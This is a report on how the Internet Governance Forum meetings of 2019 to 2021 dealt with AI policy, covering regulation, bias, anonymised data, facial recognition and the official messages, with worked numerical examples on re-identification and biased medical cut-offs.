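That afternoon about 250 people came to "Human Rights & AI Wrongs", an open forum run by the Council of Europe and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe said that about 200 ethical frameworks for AI already existed. The council's 47 member governments had decided in May to work on a legal framework, and their committee had met for the first time the week before. The Internet Governance Forum published the transcript as *OF #13 Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019).

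Joe McNamee, who had helped draft the council's recommendation on algorithms, compared AI with air travel. An airliner can have millions of parts from hundreds of suppliers, yet nobody concludes that it is impossible to say who is responsible for a failure, or that safety rules restrict innovation too much. People accept such arguments about AI, he said, because they talk about it as if it were magic. He wanted regulation to make harm unprofitable and to rule out some uses, and he dismissed "ethics" and "innovation" as lobbyists' buzzwords.

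McNamee had borrowed the comparison from Clara Neppel of the IEEE, who drew a different lesson from it. She said aviation had become safe through social norms, education and self-regulation as well as legislation. She wanted standards and certificates that would give people "informed trust" in a system. To warn against blind trust, she showed a program that was supposed to tell dogs from wolves but had learned to detect snow instead.

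Unfair treatment by an algorithm is also harder to notice than a plane crash, and the person affected may never find out. David Reichel of the EU agency said that Europe already had strong laws against discrimination, but that discrimination by AI was hard to detect. He considered human rights impact assessments the best tool available, and Kleijssen said that the council was discussing whether to make them compulsory. An official from the European Commission asked how a company could carry one out early in development, when it might not know what the final product would be. Reichel admitted that nobody had clear guidance yet.

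Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft said basic rules help companies that want to respect human rights. She asked for laws on facial recognition. She thought the technology was mostly harmless for checking one person's identity but open to misuse when governments use it to pick people out for surveillance. McNamee thought self-regulation could work if an industry had a selfish interest in a specific result that others could verify, but never if companies adopted it only under threat of legislation. An international lawyer in the audience doubted that voluntary restraint would survive competition and wanted binding rules, worldwide if possible.

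A man in the audience said that companies could observe people constantly and find the trigger that worked on each of them. He asked for a ban on business models based on manipulation. Neppel agreed that this was the most dangerous aspect of AI. She repeated a remark she had heard, that people live in Orwell's world if a company's profile of them is correct and in Kafka's if it is wrong.

The organisers reported a "broad consensus" that only clear regulation could protect human rights properly. All the panellists wanted some regulation, but Neppel and McNamee also made points in favour of self-regulation, so "only" overstates what the panel agreed on. Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019) reports agreement that facial recognition needed regulation most, especially for children, but the concerns about children in the transcript relate to social media.

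The organisers' advance description, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 OF #13 Human Rights & AI Wrongs* (2019), included the broader question of how to handle the "control problem" that arises when AI systems act more or less independently of their creators. The organisers left it out of the list of questions in their report, and the panel did not discuss it. Reichel came closest, saying that films such as *Terminator* had nothing to do with real developments and that he had never seen a computer that programs itself.

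At a workshop later that day, speakers agreed that the debate had moved from whether to regulate AI to how, and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Paul Nemitz of the European Commission pointed out that the EU's data protection law covers the use of data but not the technology. A company can therefore lawfully make a tool that someone else uses for illegal mass surveillance. Digital Watch's report on the workshop, *Data governance by AI* (2019), thus records an example of the kind of gap that Hicks thought nobody had yet found.

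### The Berlin Messages

The Berlin drafters published drafts of their messages on two mornings of the meeting, invited comments and promised a final version three weeks later. In the final messages, they treated data governance as a matter of human rights risks as well as ethics. They criticised arrangements that gave a few very large technology companies most of the access to data, while smaller businesses, developing countries and the people who supplied the data missed out. They also wrote that AI and open data could help achieve the UN's development goals.

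The drafters' only statement about discrimination was that it affects the labour market, criminal justice and access to public services. Hanna had told the main session that American courts had used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders would reoffend, and that information such as a person's postcode can carry the effects of old housing segregation into a prison sentence. The drafters left out his examples and all the main proposals from the two sessions, such as data labels, impact assessments and a legal framework for AI. They also left out autonomous weapons and job losses from automation.

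The message on manipulation comes almost word for word from the opening speech. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Internet Governance Forum*, Guterres warned that AI could help people to watch and steer what others do, bombard them with personalised adverts, sway elections, "track human rights defenders" and suppress "expressions of dissent". The drafters removed the reference to human rights defenders and changed the last phrase to "freedom of expression". They also added that AI can do these things "if not governed effectively".

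Those edits shift the blame away from governments, which are the most likely to track human rights defenders, while companies and political campaigns do most of the advertising and much of the voter manipulation. The condition presents governance as the solution, although a government in full control of AI might itself do the tracking. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. But the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 Chair's Summary* (2019) lists the edited version among the messages of Guterres and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, without mentioning that Guterres had said something stronger.

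The drafters also took a message about data flows from Merkel's speech, but left out her remarks on AI. Merkel (2019), in *Speech by Federal Chancellor Dr Angela Merkel opening the 14th Annual Meeting*, said that much of what is technically possible is not ethically desirable, and that people needed to discuss this in depth, particularly with regard to AI. She wanted them to discuss what they did not want as well as what they wanted, and observed that some in the field preferred to talk about what was possible. She named no use of AI that she would forbid.

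### How AI can identify people in anonymised data

In Paris, the drafters had warned that limits on anonymised data would harm AI. In Berlin, they pointed out the danger that AI can identify the people in such data.

Suppose a hospital in a town of 20,000 people publishes its records without names, but with each patient's sex, date of birth and diagnosis. If half the residents are women and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, 10,000 women have about 29,200 possible dates of birth (80 × 365). On average, a woman shares hers with about 0.34 other women in the town (10,000 ÷ 29,200), and about seven in ten share it with no other woman there. Anyone with a list of names and dates of birth, such as a sports club's, can often find a woman's record and read her diagnosis.

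If the hospital published only the year of birth, about 125 women would fit each record (10,000 ÷ 80). But if the records also gave the patient's occupation, one of 50 equally common ones, and her doctor's surgery, one of five, the expected number of women with any given combination would fall to 0.5 (125 ÷ 50 ÷ 5). Most women would again be the only one with their combination.

A person could do this matching by hand, but machine learning lets people use many more clues and vaguer ones, such as shopping habits or movements around a city. Removing names is not enough to keep data anonymous, because the risk depends on what other information exists, including information published years later. The drafters asked for a "policy balance" between extracting useful knowledge and protecting people's rights, but did not suggest who should set it.

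### The Best Practice Forum on AI

A Best Practice Forum had worked on AI, the Internet of Things and big data since 2018. The MAG approves such forums for one year at a time, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Preparing the Internet governance forum 2019*. Anyone could join the Best Practice Forum's mailing list and online meetings. In 2019 the organisers also ran a survey and promised to include answers received by 8 October in the draft report, according to IGF Italia's *BPF Internet of Things, Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

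The group's first report recommended cooperation between all stakeholders, attention to ethics and human rights, care over biased and incomplete data, and policies that aim at privacy and transparency, according to Digital Watch's *The IGF publishes final output of the Best Practice Forum*. In 2019 the group concentrated on using the Internet of Things, big data and AI to address social problems. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF2019 BPF IoT, Big Data, AI* (2019) covers how to build "justified trust" in these technologies, encourage their use and handle the data. Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on IoT, big data, and AI* (2019) reports that participants at the Berlin session heard about research in Mozambique on using them to deal with cyclones. In 2020 the group's work continued in a Best Practice Forum on "Data and New Technologies in an Internet Context", a title that no longer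 mentioned AI.

The reports depended on what volunteers contributed, and the secretariat stated in a disclaimer that the contents of the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things Big Data Artificial Intelligence* (2018) did not express a UN opinion. Much of the advice is also very general. Few developers would object to watching for bias, but the speakers in Geneva and Paris had disagreed about what counts as fair. The recommendations were also not binding.

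### A forum that only discusses

The Berlin meeting attracted a record 3,679 participants, but the Geneva Internet Platform wrote in its final report on Digital Watch that the meeting had made little impression on the world's media and that company boards and cabinets were unlikely to discuss its results. The platform also found the programme slow to react. The sale of the registry for .org addresses was a major news story, but it would have been missing from the agenda if the campaign group Access Now had not held a session on it. The platform put the meeting's social media reach at 180 million people, though this figure measures publicity rather than influence on policy.

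The platform's preferred remedy was "IGF Plus", a proposal from a UN panel on digital cooperation that would add new bodies to the forum. One of them would identify gaps in regulation and propose norms. Speakers in Berlin mentioned IGF Plus more than 60 times. Digital Watch's *IGF 2019 Daily 2* (2019) lists unanswered questions about the plan, including who would pay for it and whether the forum would still make no decisions.

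Guterres wanted participants to share expertise, agree on some basic principles and take them to the bodies that set rules. Merkel argued that governments could not shape the internet alone and needed a place where companies and the public could speak frankly. She admitted that even Germany had not reached consensus on copyright or data protection, which suggests that a worldwide forum could have settled little by a vote.

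There is some evidence for this defence. Almost 150 members of parliament from 56 countries came to Berlin, and they can change laws at home. A week later, the Best Practice Forum on cybersecurity presented its report to a UN working group. A youth initiative supported by Italy's national forum had led to a change in the criminal law on "revenge porn". But neither the cybersecurity report nor the youth initiative concerned AI. The closest equivalent for AI was the Council of Europe's work on a legal framework, which its governments had begun six months before they came to Berlin.

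## The online meeting of 2020 and Katowice 2021: from principles towards regulation

Poland was due to host the IGF in November 2020, but in June its government and the UN moved the meeting online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. It ran from 2 to 17 November, with open forums in the first week and the workshops and main sessions after that. In its draft summary, the IGF (2020) counted 6,136 registrations from 173 countries. That was far more than had come to Berlin, but registering for an online meeting takes much less effort than travelling to one. Getting into a session was harder than registering. Digital Watch's *#IGF2020* (2020) counted 12 steps.

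The 2020 programme's four tracks were data, environment, inclusion and trust. As in Berlin, AI had no track of its own. The IGF's list of transcripts, which leaves out the preliminary events, has only four sessions with AI in their titles, on ethics, health, public emergencies and trust. Halfway through the main programme, Digital Watch analysed more than 60 transcripts and found that AI was among the less prominent topics, while the word "data" had already come up more than 2,000 times.

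### Data tools against COVID-19

The main session on data, on 9 November, was about what governments could learn from their use of data in the pandemic. The moderator, Gabriella Razzano of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, observed that data-driven technologies had worked better against the virus in some countries than in others, according to the institute's *Strong participation by RIA at IGF 2020* (2020).

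The official messages from the session also use the term "data-driven technologies" and do not mention AI. The drafters wrote that many governments and companies had data policies, but that these policies had failed in a crisis, when people needed accurate data immediately. They thought data could be accurate without compromising privacy. They also wanted legal and ethical frameworks to stop such technologies from deepening inequality, and to let people share their data knowing that nobody would use it for another purpose.

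Digital Watch was more specific about AI, calling it "crucial" in giving early warning of the virus, checking temperatures, tracing contacts, analysing lung scans and developing drugs, but gave no figures for how well any of this worked. Participants were more critical of contact-tracing apps, which use a phone's location or its distance from other phones to find people who may have met an infected person. They complained that the apps collected too much data, that nobody knew how long governments would keep it, and that few people in marginalised communities installed the apps.

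The messages on data nevertheless stated that the apps had shown that people were willing to share data for the public good if they could trust the system, but acknowledged that some governments' apps had not earned that trust. The low take-up in marginalised communities suggests that the claim holds only for some people, and anyone who did not install an app was also missing from its data.

### People missing from the data

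According to the IGF website, the secretariat wrote the 2020 messages from organisers' reports, live discussions and transcripts. It published a first version for comment on 17 November, the meeting's closing day, and promised that the final version would follow three weeks later.

The main message on AI in that first version (IGF, 2020) is that AI depends on the data people feed it. If the data leave some people out, AI can deepen their exclusion, and in health this "can have fatal consequences". The message includes no example.

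Suppose a hospital wants a program to detect a dangerous infection from a blood test scored from 0 to 100. The infection raises the score, but people in one remote region have a harmless inherited trait that lowers it by 20 points, whether they are ill or healthy. The table gives the share of each group that scores above each of two possible cut-offs.

| Score | Ill, city | Healthy, city | Ill, remote region | Healthy, remote region |
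| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 60 | 90% | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| Above 40 | 98% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The program learns from 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy patients, all from the city, because the region's clinics keep their records on paper. It chooses a cut-off of 60 over 40 because 60 produces fewer mistakes. At 60, it misses 100 ill people and raises false alarms for 100 healthy ones, a total of 200 mistakes. At 40, it misses 20 ill people and raises false alarms for 500 healthy ones, a total of 520.

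The program then misses 10 of every 100 ill people in the city, but 60 of every 100 in the remote region. If the hospital tests the program on other city records, it will not notice this difference, because the program is right 90 percent of the time on those records.

Adding some of the missing people does not solve the problem. If the hospital adds 50 ill and 50 healthy patients from the region, a cut-off of 60 results in 231 mistakes and a cut-off of 40 in 530, so the program still uses 60. It still misses 30 of the region's 50 ill patients and is still right for 89 percent of all patients. The hospital has to count the mistakes for each group separately, much as Layla El Asri's fairness rule in Paris would require. It could then give the region its own cut-off of 40, which would miss only five of the 50 ill patients.

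But the hospital can do this only if it records who comes from the region or has the trait, and somebody could misuse that record. The drafters asked for wider data sets and action against bias, but warned that including minorities must not expose them to targeted surveillance or deprive them of access to services. They also wanted clearer consent, especially for marginalised communities, under the slogan "Nothing about me without me". They did not explain what to do when these aims conflict, for example when members of a small minority refuse consent and a medical program therefore works badly for them.

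The drafters also wrote that governments and companies must not replicate or amplify real inequalities through data. This goes further than the Paris message on data, because it covers Joanna Bryson's case of a machine that learns an existing inequality accurately.

Several messages trace gaps in the data to lack of internet access. About three billion people were offline, so they supplied little of the data used to train AI systems. The drafters wanted developing countries to plan for data and internet access together, and thought one-off projects would not be enough. At a workshop, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa said that donors who used to pay for surveys for public statistics were now paying for AI and big data. Good surveys include people who are offline, so cutting them makes it harder to find out whom the other data leave out.

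The environment messages, which the IGF (2020) published together with those on data, contain the only other mention of AI in a different track. They suggest that AI developers could help to collect, analyse and share environmental data.

### Katowice and the new issue area on regulation

Poland held its meeting in Katowice a year later, on 6–10 December 2021, with many people still taking part online. The IGF (2021) reported 10,371 registrations in its summary, and more than 2,700 people came in person. The MAG replaced the four tracks with six issue areas, which it chose after a public call, in the hope of more focused discussions:

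- economic and social inclusion, together with human rights
- internet access for everyone, with connections good enough to be useful
- emerging regulation, covering markets, content, data and the protection of consumers
- the environment and climate change
- digital cooperation and inclusive ways of governing the internet
- trust, security and stability

Emerging regulation was the new theme in 2021. Earlier meetings had discussed laws under themes such as data governance, but now participants could propose sessions on regulation itself. AI was again missing from the theme titles, although it had many more sessions than in 2020. The IGF's list of transcripts has 20 sessions with AI in their titles, 14 of them after the preliminary day and none of them main sessions. The three most prominent topics were sustainable development, interdisciplinary approaches and internet access, according to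 eTrade for all's *IGF 2021 Final report* (2021).

### The main session on regulation

The main session on regulation and the open internet took place on 9 December. The IGF planned 20 minutes each for data, content and AI, according to the session's page (2021). Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation moderated from the Vatican. Two of the six listed speakers never spoke: a Russian member of parliament, who was busy presenting a bill, and Sally Radwan of the Egyptian government, the only African on the list. The IGF published the transcript as *Main Session Regulation and the open, interoperable, and interconnected Internet* (2021).

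Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, was working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April. She said the EU would regulate particular uses of AI rather than AI itself. Authorities already check that toys, lifts and medical products are safe, and she wanted people to have similar grounds for trusting an AI system on the market. She admitted that AI was harder to check than a toy. She expected a year or two of intense work on the law, which the EU adopted in 2024.

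Kurbalija praised the EU for asking what existing law could do about AI before discussing the rest, the order Peggy Hicks had recommended in Berlin. The Commission did not think existing law was enough, as it had shown by proposing a new one.

Carolina Aguerre, an academic in Argentina, had served on the expert group for UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, where UNESCO had wanted her experience of internet governance. UNESCO's General Conference had adopted the Recommendation two weeks earlier, by acclamation according to ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*. She said little about its contents, but argued that nobody could discuss AI without also discussing the internet and data. Companies use AI to filter content, for example, and that content is itself data.

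Jutta Croll, a German specialist in children's rights, recommended new guidance in which UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, asks for fairness, transparency and explanations that children can understand. She said that many people use AI without knowing it, and that there was no real research on how it affects small children's development.

Vint Cerf of Google, one of the internet's designers, thought people should worry about the ethics of all software. Ordinary programming errors let criminals into computers, so he believed developers have a duty to test and repair their products. He wanted rules to be as uniform as possible worldwide. But he expected the first few attempts to fail, and advised governments to test ideas before writing one big law, just as engineers had gone through four versions of the internet's protocols.

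Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, objected that ethical principles were not enough. She asked who was building and training the systems, and whether it was "a white man sitting in Silicon Valley" or in Europe, making AI for a woman in Pakistan or Bangladesh. As an example, she said that women in South Asia receive rape threats in local languages and the platforms' AI does not recognise them. She asked how much money the companies were putting into fixing this.

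This is the same kind of failure as in the hospital example. A filter that learns mostly from English will miss threats in languages that its data hardly cover, however good its maker's principles are. Cerf gave a reason why filters do especially badly in small languages. Current methods need huge amounts of abusive text to learn from, which he found "kind of unnerving". He also called the tools brittle. Hiring more varied staff, as Dad wanted, would help companies notice the failure, but they would still have to pay for the data.

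Dad also complained that developing countries were missing from the discussion. A group in Dhaka had asked how AI could work in rural areas of developing countries. She replied that she was discussing AI at the IGF but had never had the chance to do so in Pakistan, where people were still arguing about internet access, shutdowns and censorship. "Are we taking along all of these countries in this conversation?" she asked. "I don't think so."

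Kumpula-Natri, an engineer herself, agreed that diversity mattered but thought it difficult to set a quota for every company by law, and preferred softer measures. She also thought connecting schools would help the areas around them.

Dad's warning about copied laws is harder to answer. She said that governments elsewhere borrow European rules, often without courts strong enough to prevent abuse, and that vague misinformation laws are then used against journalists and ordinary citizens. If she is right, Cerf's uniform rules would have very different effects in Helsinki and Lahore. She had data protection and content laws in mind, but a government could misuse a copied AI law in the same way.

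The organisers' takeaways include a call to bring in all countries and a suggestion to test rules in regulatory sandboxes, but leave out AI and Dad's criticism of ethical principles. Digital Watch's *Regulation and the open, interoperable, and interconnected internet* (2021) includes the criticism, but reports only that she "wondered" whether developing countries were involved.

### Two workshops on AI

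Digital Watch's *AI ethics & internet governance* (2021) reports that the workshop on AI ethics on 10 December discussed whether AI and robots would threaten people in the long run, but it gives no panellist's answer. Matthieu Guitton, a professor at Laval University in Canada, came closest to answering. He said that AI systems differ in how independently they act, and asked how much power over their lives people would allow them. His question assumes that people will be able to decide, and the account doesn't mention anyone asking what would happen if a system took more power than people had given it.

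The other speakers dealt with existing products. Lu Wei of Zhejiang University worried about privacy and about "filter bubbles", in which people see only what confirms their opinions. Renata Carlos Daou, a student at Pennsylvania State University, said AI lacked empathy and that companies should think beyond profit. Lola Xie, a doctoral student there, had studied influencers who describe their recovery from eating disorders. She found that recommendation algorithms favoured negative role models over advice on prevention and healthy habits. The companies do not explain how the algorithms work, so people looking for help cannot tell why they are shown particular content. The panel also feared that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and suggested that poorer ones invest more in education and training.

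Participants in a workshop on 8 December discussed how governments should write AI policy. The workshop built on a UNESCO report that applies the agency's principles for the internet to AI. Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder approaches for the design of AI policies* (2021) reports that participants valued transparency, inclusion and an effort to understand everyone involved. This advice covers who should write the rules and how, but not what the rules should require. The workshop did better than the main session, however, on the absence Dad complained of. The IGF (2021) lists two speakers from Africa and one from an Asian government, as well as Joanna Bryson.

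Speakers at smaller events supported Dad's point about who builds AI. In the transcript of the IGF's *Event #26 Ensuring Diversity in the AI World* (2021), one speaker said that five countries and 200 firms produced most of the developments in AI. Another event, a town hall, discussed the draft AI Act. In *Town Hall #19 Paving the Road for the European Regulation on AI*, nicoediaz (2021), one of its organisers, considered the draft's ethical principles sound but foresaw difficulties with international law and with putting the rules into practice.

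### The Katowice Messages

For the Katowice Messages, the secretariat relied more on the organisers, asking them to identify the main takeaways and calls for action at the end of each session. It then compiled these into a draft. Anyone could comment until 20 December, according to gov.pl's *The Katowice Message, IGF 2021* (2022), and the secretariat finished the text on 6 January 2022.

This method gives organisers a good deal of influence. The message on the security of digital products closely follows the takeaways that the IGF (2021) published in its report on a single workshop. Readers cannot tell this, because the drafters did not say which session each message came from. The Polish government called the messages the forum's "conclusions", but the IGF (2021) describes them as an overview for decision-makers.

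The table lists the messages that concern AI, including two that do so without naming it.

| Issue area | Message | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic and social inclusion and human rights | AI should be inclusive, non-discriminatory, auditable and rooted in democracy, the rule of law and human rights | Law, softer rules and self-regulation together |
| Economic and social inclusion and human rights | Platforms should be open about how they treat harmful content, admit the limits of automated moderation and respect free expression | Better company policies |
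| Economic and social inclusion and human rights | States might suspend technologies that violate human rights and lack adequate regulation, such as facial recognition | Further discussion, because participants disagreed |
| Trust, security and stability | Responsible use of AI algorithms protects human rights and avoids biases that worsen inequality | Policies against misuse, where needed |

The drafters wanted open security standards for the Internet of Things, but they did not ask for technical standards for AI in any of the messages. The message on trust is nearly circular, because nobody would call a use of AI responsible if it violated human rights.

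The message on facial recognition is the most informative. In Katowice the drafters reported that participants still disagreed about a moratorium and about a binding international agreement on technology and human rights, whereas in Paris they had reported an agreement on human rights that the transcript does not contain. They did not identify who was on which side, but governments reading the text could at least see that the matter was open.

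The Berlin drafters had left out human rights impact assessments, but a message about technology in general now includes a call for them throughout a technology's life cycle, in addition to regulation by states. Two sessions in Katowice were about such assessments for AI.

The messages on emerging regulation do not mention AI, although it was one of the main session's three subjects. They advise governments to look to video games for inspiration. The messages also omit autonomous weapons, the dangers of more capable AI, the AI Act and UNESCO's Recommendation. The message on workers' rights is about platform and digital work rather than automation.

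### After Katowice

AI finally appeared in the title of a theme at the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, "Addressing Advanced Technologies, including AI". A Policy Network on AI, which is open to all and writes recommendations between meetings, began work in 2023. *Unlocking the potential of AI standards through multi-stakeholder collaboration* (Alania, 2023) noted that AI was prominent throughout that year's programme. The network presented a report on AI governance in Riyadh in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *Main Session* reports that participants in a main session on the network's work discussed who should be liable for harm, AI's effect on the environment and unequal access to it.
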